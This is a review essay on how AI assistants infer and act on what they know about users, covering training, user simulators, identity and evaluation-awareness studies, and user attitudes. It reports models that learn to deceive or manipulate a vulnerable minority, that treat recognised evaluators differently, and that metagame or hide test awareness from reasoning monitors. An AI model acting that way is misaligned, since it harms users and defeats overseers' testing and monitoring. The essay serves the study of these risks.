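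Targeting also makes the behaviour hard to detect. If a model misleads 2% of its users, a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity as it did before training.

The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety data, even as 75% of the training examples, barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting but made the model look better on the standard tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting it led the model to stop lying about the ticket and instead discourage users from travelling, which is harder to recognize as manipulation.

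The researchers also asked a model trained with 10% gameable users to reason in writing before it replied. It almost always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user, although its training had not included written reasoning. This text may not reflect how the model reached its answer, but the result means that a model's stated concern for the user is weak evidence that its advice is good.

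All the users were simulated, and the researchers call the smoking setting unrealistic. They cite a concurrent study by Wen and others in which models learned from real people's ratings to convince evaluators that wrong answers were right. According to the later work on GPT-4o and user profiles, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from real users may have contributed to sycophancy, and many models agree with users more when they have more information about them. None of this other work tests whether a model learns to single out a vulnerable minority of real people.

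### Training for better partners

A reward can also lead a model to find out what users want. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, argue that assistants guess at vague requests because training usually scores one reply at a time, and a clarifying question earns little by itself. Their method scores a reply m by how the rest of the conversation goes:

reward(m) = E[ R(h, m, f | g) ]

Here h is the conversation so far, f is a possible continuation, g is the user's goal, and E is the average over several continuations. Another language model simulates the user to generate these continuations. The score R combines success at the task, a penalty for making the user read and write too much, and a rating of how engaging the conversation was.

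The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to help with documents, code and mathematics. It did 18.5% better on the tasks, in relative terms, than the same model with instructions to ask questions. In mathematics, it solved 16.5% of the problems instead of 12.5%. When 201 people wrote documents with an assistant's help, the method raised their satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. Satisfaction is another form of approval, so the time saved is better evidence that the assistant helped.

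The researchers didn't look for a user model inside the network, but their method raised a small Qwen model's rate of genuine follow-ups in the tests by Shekkizhar and colleagues.

CollabLLM's reward differs from a thumbs-up mainly because it checks the result against a known solution. In the booking setting, a reward that checked whether the user had a ticket would have penalized the lie. Training on what happens later in the conversation doesn't help by itself. The model in the smoking setting was also trained this way, and it learned to steer users towards whatever made them rate it well.

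These experiments all rely on simulated users, so it matters how closely those users resemble real ones. Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *HUMANLM*, found that simulators trained to copy people's replies often reproduce habits such as emoji but not the point of the reply. Their method also has the simulator describe the person's beliefs, goals, emotions, values, stance and way of communicating, and a judge model rewards descriptions that fit what the person wrote. For example, if the real reader of a wildfire story felt for the victims and disagreed with the government's policy, the simulated reader should too.

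On 216,000 replies from 26,000 real users, HumanLM beat the best alternative for each type of text by an average of 16.3%. The task is still very hard, and HumanLM's average score was only 13.2 out of 100. The researchers also had 111 people reply to a Reddit post and compare their replies with simulated ones. Of the participants, 55.9% found HumanLM's version mostly similar or nearly identical to their own, against 45.0% for the next-best simulator. The judge inferred people's states from their writing, and nobody asked them how they felt. The study therefore shows that the descriptions help predict replies, but not that the descriptions are true.

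A better simulator would make training for helpfulness more realistic, but it would also let a system trained on approval practise manipulating more realistic simulated people.

### Would a fully informed user endorse it?

Choi and colleagues likewise argue that a model of the user helps a system earn reward both legitimately and by exploiting the person who gives the reward. As a rule of thumb, they propose that personalization is probably legitimate if a fully informed user would endorse it.

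The rule works well when a behaviour depends on the user not knowing something. Travellers who learned that their booking had failed would not approve of the assistant's claim that it had succeeded. Ana would probably object if she learned that the assistant had called her report ready because it expected her to dislike a correction. By contrast, a writer would have no reason to object if they learned that CollabLLM asks about tone because it is unsure what they want.

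The test of whether a fully informed user would endorse the chatbot's behavior is harder to apply when the user wants something harmful. A user who is eager to take drugs may still endorse the chatbot's encouragement after learning why the chatbot gave it. If full information also includes how the drugs will affect the user's life, asking the user today isn't enough, and somebody has to predict what a wiser version of the user would say. A system trained on approval is a poor choice to make that prediction, since the models in the therapy experiment readily found reasons why harmful advice was good for the user.

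What the user is told also matters. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI system. This made no significant difference to how much a sycophantic reply affected their judgment. But participants didn't learn that the reply had been written to take their side, which is the information the rule calls for. A more direct test would show users what the assistant had inferred about them and the answer it would have given without that inference, then ask which answer they wanted.

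A user's endorsement also doesn't show that a behaviour is harmless to other people. Ana might knowingly choose an assistant that always takes her side against her colleague, and the colleague would suffer some of the harm. An assistant can also be right to do something the user would not endorse, such as refusing to help them hurt another person. The rule is therefore most useful for detecting deception of the user, and other harms need a separate test.

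### From training runs to products

Training experiments can show that a reward can produce a behaviour, but the rates they report depend on the researchers' choices. Williams and colleagues set the share of gameable users in their simulation at 2% and did not measure how many real people would reward harmful advice. Their argument requires only that some people would and that a model can identify them from their messages.

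Bhattacharjee and colleagues likewise describe their profile experiment as a stress test, not an estimate of what happens in deployed products. Without a profile, the rate of inappropriate agreement on their messages ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across models, so one assistant's rate is a poor guide to another's. OpenAI's account concerns a real product but includes no rate.

To estimate one, a developer could randomly sample ordinary conversations, identify which of the users' claims were wrong, and compare the assistant's replies with and without information about each user. The developer would have to break the results down by kind of user, because an overall average could hide an assistant that misleads only a few.

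## How deployed assistants treat the users they recognize or infer

A deployed assistant often has information about its user before the user types anything. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, adds the user's account e-mail address to the text the model reads. If Ana logs in with her work address, the model gets her name and employer.

*User awareness in frontier models* (2026), a Transluce study by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, describes several other ways agents can learn about their users. Agents can write facts about a user into memory files and read them in later sessions. The agent OpenClaw asks for the user's name during setup. An agent that can open files may find the user's name in personal documents or in the settings of Git, a tool programmers use to track changes to code.

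*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *memory*, which stores facts taken from what the user wrote, from *inference*, which goes beyond those facts. If Ana asks for help with a note requesting sick leave, the assistant may store that she asked. It could also infer something about her health, her job and her relationship with her manager. ChatGPT and some other assistants let users read and delete stored memories. But if a model makes an inference anew in each conversation, there is no entry to delete.

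Models can infer more about users from their writing style. *Language Models Model Us* (2024) gave GPT-3.5 essays from dating profiles, about 300 words per person, after removing profiles that contained words stating the author's gender. The model guessed gender correctly 86% of the time, against 50% for a baseline based only on how common each answer was. It also beat the baseline on education (79% against 56%) and ethnicity (82% against 60%), but did much worse than the baseline on sexual orientation (67% against 93%). The post also recounts that an early version of GPT-4 identified the prolific online writer Gwern by name from a 300-word comment, though few users have published enough for a model to identify them this way.

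### The same questions under 280 names

*User awareness* means that a system infers who in particular it is talking to and acts on that. To measure it, Zhong and colleagues gave Claude the same questions under 280 identities. They supplied each identity through an e-mail address, a folder name and a memory file. There were four groups of 70:

| Group | Name | Affiliation or job |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known people in AI | Real | Their real organization |
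| Unknown people in AI | Invented | The same organizations |
| Celebrities outside AI, such as actors and footballers | Real | Their real profession |
| General population | Invented | An ordinary job |

The first two groups differ only in whether the model could recognize the name. The unknown people in AI have the same names as the general-population group, so comparing these two shows the effect of the affiliation alone.

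The researchers used four tasks, with about 100 questions in each:

- **Predicting its own conduct.** Claude reads a dilemma, such as whether to give a food voucher to a starving person who isn't on the approved list. It answers yes or no, then says how confident it is that it would really act that way.
- **Estimating its ability.** Claude sees a very hard exam question and estimates its chance of solving it, without trying.
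- **Grading.** Claude scores an assistant's reply from 1 to 10.
- **Borderline requests.** Claude answers questions that might or might not be harmful, such as how to create a convincing hoax for educational purposes. A second model, which doesn't see the user's identity, judges whether the answer refuses, gives real help or treats the user with suspicion.

Claude answered well-known people in AI slightly differently from the general population. Its confidence in its own conduct was 1.4 percentage points lower on average, its estimated chance of solving a hard problem was 1.5 points lower, and the grades it gave were 0.11 points lower out of 10. It also reasoned in writing more often before answering. The differences were in the same direction but smaller for unknown people at the same organizations. Claude's confidence in its conduct barely changed for celebrities outside AI, so fame alone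 doesn't explain the result.

A few names had much larger effects. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, confidence fell by 5.0 points, nearly eight times the standard deviation of the averages for ordinary users (about 0.6 points). Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat Askell's borderline requests with suspicion, and 14 points more likely to do so for the linguist Emily Bender. Zhong and colleagues ranked all 280 identities by the overall size of their effect, and the 23 safety researchers among them took the top five places and eight of the top ten.

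Zhong and colleagues stress that the results are not evidence about the people named, and that the effects almost certainly arose unintentionally in training. Nobody in the experiment was the person Claude took them for, so an impostor could in principle get the same treatment. However, the average rate of outright refusal was about the same for well-known people in AI as for everyone else.

The averages probably overstate how much a user's identity matters in general, because the researchers chose tasks and models that had shown an effect in a pilot and deliberately included many safety researchers. Several pilot tasks, mostly ones with fairly objective answers, showed no effect. The study also compares the estimates Claude gives different users but doesn't check them against what Claude can do. Lower confidence about a very hard exam question might well be more accurate, in which case ordinary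 users got the worse estimate.

### Effects that the written reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of trouble. In the main experiment, Claude's reasoning mentioned the user's identity in only 0.84% of the trials examined, and the possibility that it was being tested in 1.5%. Anthropic provides only a summary of Claude Sonnet 5's reasoning, which may omit some mentions.

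Claude's confidence in its own conduct shifts when the user is a well-known person in AI, and 80–83% of that shift remained when Zhong and colleagues turned off written reasoning. They also tried invented users whose memory files described their work as testing Claude for misaligned behaviour. For these users, confidence fell by 3.8 points with reasoning on but only 1.7 points with it off. For some of them, nearly half the responses included reasoning about being tested. Recognizing a name and reading a job description therefore seem to affect the model in at least partly different ways.

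Zhong and colleagues then compared Askell with four invented users on 24 models from six families. Confidence was lower for Askell than for ordinary users in 22 of the models, and the difference was statistically significant in 16. No model showed a significant difference in the other direction. Newer models didn't consistently show larger or smaller effects.

Most of the newest models mentioned the user less often in their reasoning. GLM-4.6 referred to the user's identity in 64% of its reasoning texts and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%. The newest Claude and GPT models did so in under 3%, although several still gave Askell different answers. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63%. So for most of the newest models, a monitor that reads the reasoning would rarely detect that the user's identity had affected the answer.

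The names that matter most may differ between models. When the researchers ran all 280 identities on GLM-5.2, safety researchers and people with safety affiliations again had the largest effects, but Eliezer Yudkowsky came first and Askell 45th. An invented person with an address at Redwood Research, a safety organization, came second. The researchers used a simpler set-up without Claude Code, which may explain part of the difference.

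### Tests with invented names

Safety tests usually feature invented people and companies, and such tests can't detect whether a model behaves differently towards people it recognizes. The differences found so far look fairly harmless, but Zhong and colleagues worry about a model that behaves well with nearly everyone and manipulates a few powerful people, or that deliberately performs worse when it recognizes an evaluator.

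An Anthropic address alone changed the answers of many of the 24 models, though less than Askell's name did. An employee who tests a model from a work account may therefore see answers that ordinary users wouldn't get.

Testers can look for this by repeating some of their tests under several real and invented identities, but preventing it is harder. In the grading task, telling the model to be objective reduced the gap between users but didn't remove it. Three detailed marking schemes removed it, but a fourth, longer one didn't.

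### What real conversations reveal

Most users aren't famous, so an assistant has to infer things about them from what they write. Earlier studies found that models do this well, but often tested them on conversations that were generated by a language model or a template and contained plenty of clues. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) used about 34,500 conversations between chatbots and real people who had also reported facts about themselves, such as age, gender and education.

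Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, first tried to guess these facts from single conversations. It beat the strategy of always giving the most common answer in only two of seven categories, gender (58.6 against 49.8 out of 100) and English proficiency (70.4 against 58.9). On education it scored 33.0 against 59.7. Its written reasoning was switched off to save computing costs, so it may be capable of better scores. Probes on two smaller models generally beat guessing, but not by much.

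They then ended each conversation with a question, such as what salary to ask for or whether to see a doctor, and had three models with 8 to 27 billion parameters answer it. Some groups of users got significantly different answers, but the differences were small. Where recommended salaries differed significantly, the gap between the two groups furthest apart averaged about $360 and never exceeded $571. Recommendations for individual conversations could differ by as much as $20,000.

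The topic of the conversation was usually the best predictor of these differences. Users who had been discussing luxury travel got higher salary recommendations, while those who had mentioned a tight budget or a job search got lower ones. The table shows how far Google's Gemma differed on average in the salaries it recommended to two users:

| | Same demographic group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
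| Same topic | $1,494 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,678 | $1,681 |

Two people from the same group who discuss the same topic still get recommendations almost $1,500 apart. A different topic adds about $180 to that gap, and a different group adds at most $14. The topics in this dataset are broad, so some of the gap between people who discuss the same topic may reflect finer differences in what they talked about.

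Topic can also produce differences between groups without the model inferring anyone's group. For example, younger users discuss job searches more often, and those conversations lead to lower salary recommendations. Topic explains only part of the pattern, because accounting for it reduced the estimated influence of demographic facts by about 14%. Some links are hard to explain at all. Assistants were more likely, for instance, to tell users to see a doctor if they had been talking about pets.

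The results from Transluce and from Neplenbroek and colleagues are compatible. Zhong and colleagues told the model who the user was and measured the effects, while Neplenbroek and colleagues tested whether a model could infer facts about the user. A name can connect the user to everything the model learned about that person in training, whereas one conversation about recipes may reveal almost nothing. The accurate guesses from dating profiles are also consistent with this, because people write those profiles to describe themselves.

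What Ana has just been discussing is thus probably a better predictor of an assistant's advice to her than her age or gender. That could change if the assistant remembers years of her conversations, because the models were given only a small sample of each person's writing in both the dating essays and the real conversations. Neplenbroek and colleagues also added questions to conversations where the users had not asked them, and the models that gave advice were fairly small.

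### Taking the user for a tester

An assistant may also infer why someone is asking. Evaluation awareness is partly this kind of inference, since a message could come from someone who needs help or from someone testing the assistant.

Knowing that a model suspects a test isn't enough to predict what it will do, because its behavior can also depend on what it thinks the examiner wants. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) examined the reasoning of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, and separated the suspicion that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions from the suspicion that the user was testing its boundaries. The first interpretation predicted compliance, with a gap of 24 to 46 percentage points.

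*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a broader pattern called *metagaming*, in which a model reasons about how its task will be graded or monitored when grading and monitoring aren't part of the scenario it was given. A model can do this without determining whether it is in a test, and it may be wrong about what the graders want. For example, a model given an impossible coding task reasoned about whether hidden tests would catch its workaround.

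OpenAI traced this reasoning through part of the training of o3, a model it released in 2025. That part aimed to improve capabilities and came before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of answers in which the model mentioned that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although it hadn't trained on such tests. Metagaming in general also increased on capability tests. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise, since metagaming increased even on a test where the reasoning stayed about the same length.

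Later training had mixed effects. In a test that pressures the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of answers and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or only stopped writing such thoughts down. In a quiz where a high score would block the model's release, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misbehaviour from 1.7% to 10.8%.

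More recent figures come mainly from *system cards*, the documents in which developers report their tests of a new model:

- **Claude Mythos Preview.** According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's card, the model's activations showed that it considered the possibility of a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. In a breakdown by turn, 7.6% of turns showed clear awareness, but the model put it into words in only about one in seven of those.
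- **Claude Sonnet 5.** Anthropic reports that this model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier ones. Its activations largely distinguish tests from real use, but the effects on its behaviour have so far been modest.
- **Claude Mythos 5.** Anthropic describes its rates of evaluation awareness and reasoning about grading as significant, and says that the model doesn't always put them into words. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, takes a more specific figure from the card. In coding tasks where cheating the grader was a high risk, about 24% of training episodes showed hidden awareness of being graded. This affected how the model presented its work, but not the code.
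- **GPT-6 Astra.** OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on metagaming that the model puts into words. In a later revision, OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

How often a model mentions tests depends on the test as well as the model. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 mentions tests more often, while Transluce found that the newest Claude models rarely do. Transluce asked short questions, and Anthropic's behavioural tests may look more like tests, which could explain the difference.

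Signs of suspicion are much rarer in real use than in tests. OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of sampled conversations between its staff and its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. Robo Rhythms' *Claude Knew It Was Being Tested 26% of the Time* reports that Anthropic found signs of test awareness in Claude's activations on 26% of the problems in a standard coding test, in 16% of cases in a safety test and in under 1% of real conversations.

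Even a low false-positive rate means that a model mistakes many ordinary users for testers. Suppose one conversation in a thousand is a test, and a model suspects it is being tested in 16% of tests and 1% of real conversations. In a million conversations, it would have this suspicion in 160 tests and 9,990 real conversations, so it would be wrong about 98% of the time. If it behaves more carefully when it suspects a test, it will give that extra care to some ordinary users but not to most of them.

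Some of Transluce's results might also have occurred because the model suspected a test, since a safety researcher is more likely than most people to be testing it. The invented user at Redwood Research fits this explanation. OpenAI notes that its models use the word "Redwood" in their reasoning for many things related to deception, evaluation or alignment. However, Claude rarely mentioned a test in the experiment, and the researchers didn't read its activations, so they can't confirm this.

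### Which inferences users accept

Monteiro and colleagues asked 18 regular ChatGPT users what they thought of inferences drawn from their own conversations. The researchers built a tool that reads a person's exported chat history, extracts facts, and uses a language model to infer the person's identity, personality, interests, habits, relationships and goals. Participants chose one inference of each kind to rate, and the tool added the one it classified as most sensitive. Participants gave 215 ratings in total.

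Most participants were more curious than upset. They rated 77% of the inferences as accurate, and their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5. Still, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. They most disliked inferences that were both intrusive and surprising. These 23 inferences had an average comfort of 1.7, compared with 3.2 for the 12 that were intrusive but expected. One woman was startled by an inference that she might be socially isolated, because she hadn't expected that the system could work that out.

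Participants rated 23 of the 166 inferences they considered accurate as not useful for the system to have. Someone who used ChatGPT mainly for work, for example, saw no need for it to remember family matters. Other inferences were wrong because the tool had misinterpreted why something was in the chat. It treated a detail in a pasted job advertisement as a fact about the applicant, and a single request as a lasting habit.

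Participants' comfort depended even more on who would use the inference and for what purpose. They were fairly comfortable with the AI company using it to improve their conversations (3.8 out of 5), but not with advertisers using it to target them (2.6) or outside tools using it to act on their behalf (2.3). Each option combined a recipient with a purpose, so it is unclear which of these people objected to. Participants were most protective of inferences about their relationships and least protective of those about their interests.

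Participants wanted controls that a single switch for turning memory off does not offer. They wanted to correct or remove false inferences and keep some accurate ones from spreading further. Some wanted inferences from a single task to expire when the task was over. Several wanted to approve each action by an outside tool. Monteiro and colleagues recommend showing users the messages behind each inference, because participants used this evidence to decide what to correct or restrict.

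The study is small, and the participants were mostly young, lived in the United States and were very familiar with AI. The inferences came from the researchers' tool, and ChatGPT may draw different ones. Participants judged statements about themselves but did not judge the replies those statements would lead to. Someone might accept "you are worried about money" as a description and still object to hearing about fewer flights because of it, as happened to the user in the dashboard study whom the chatbot took to be poor.

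### What outsiders can learn from a product

An outsider can show that a clue affects an assistant's answer by changing only that clue and keeping everything else the same. Transluce used this method to attribute a difference to a name. The method doesn't require access to the model's activations, so researchers can use it on the most advanced commercial assistants. But the result holds only for the version they tested. Zhong and colleagues had to fix the version of Claude Code and the date it reported so that others could repeat the experiment, while its users get regular updates.

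Such an experiment can't show what the model inferred. A lower grade for a safety researcher's request might come from recognizing the person, from suspecting a test, or from an association between certain names and a cautious style of writing. Distinguishing between these explanations would require access to the model's activations, which outsiders don't have.

Outsiders also can't see how often each clue occurs in real use, or what happens to users afterwards. Transluce's figures show how a name can change an answer, but outsiders won't know how many users this affects until a developer compares real sessions with and without the e-mail address and publishes the results.

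Random samples also tend to miss rare effects, such as the harm to the 2% of users who were gameable in the training experiments. Transluce found large effects because its researchers had guessed which people to try. They guessed well for Claude, but on GLM-5.2 the second-largest effect came from an invented person they had included only as a control.
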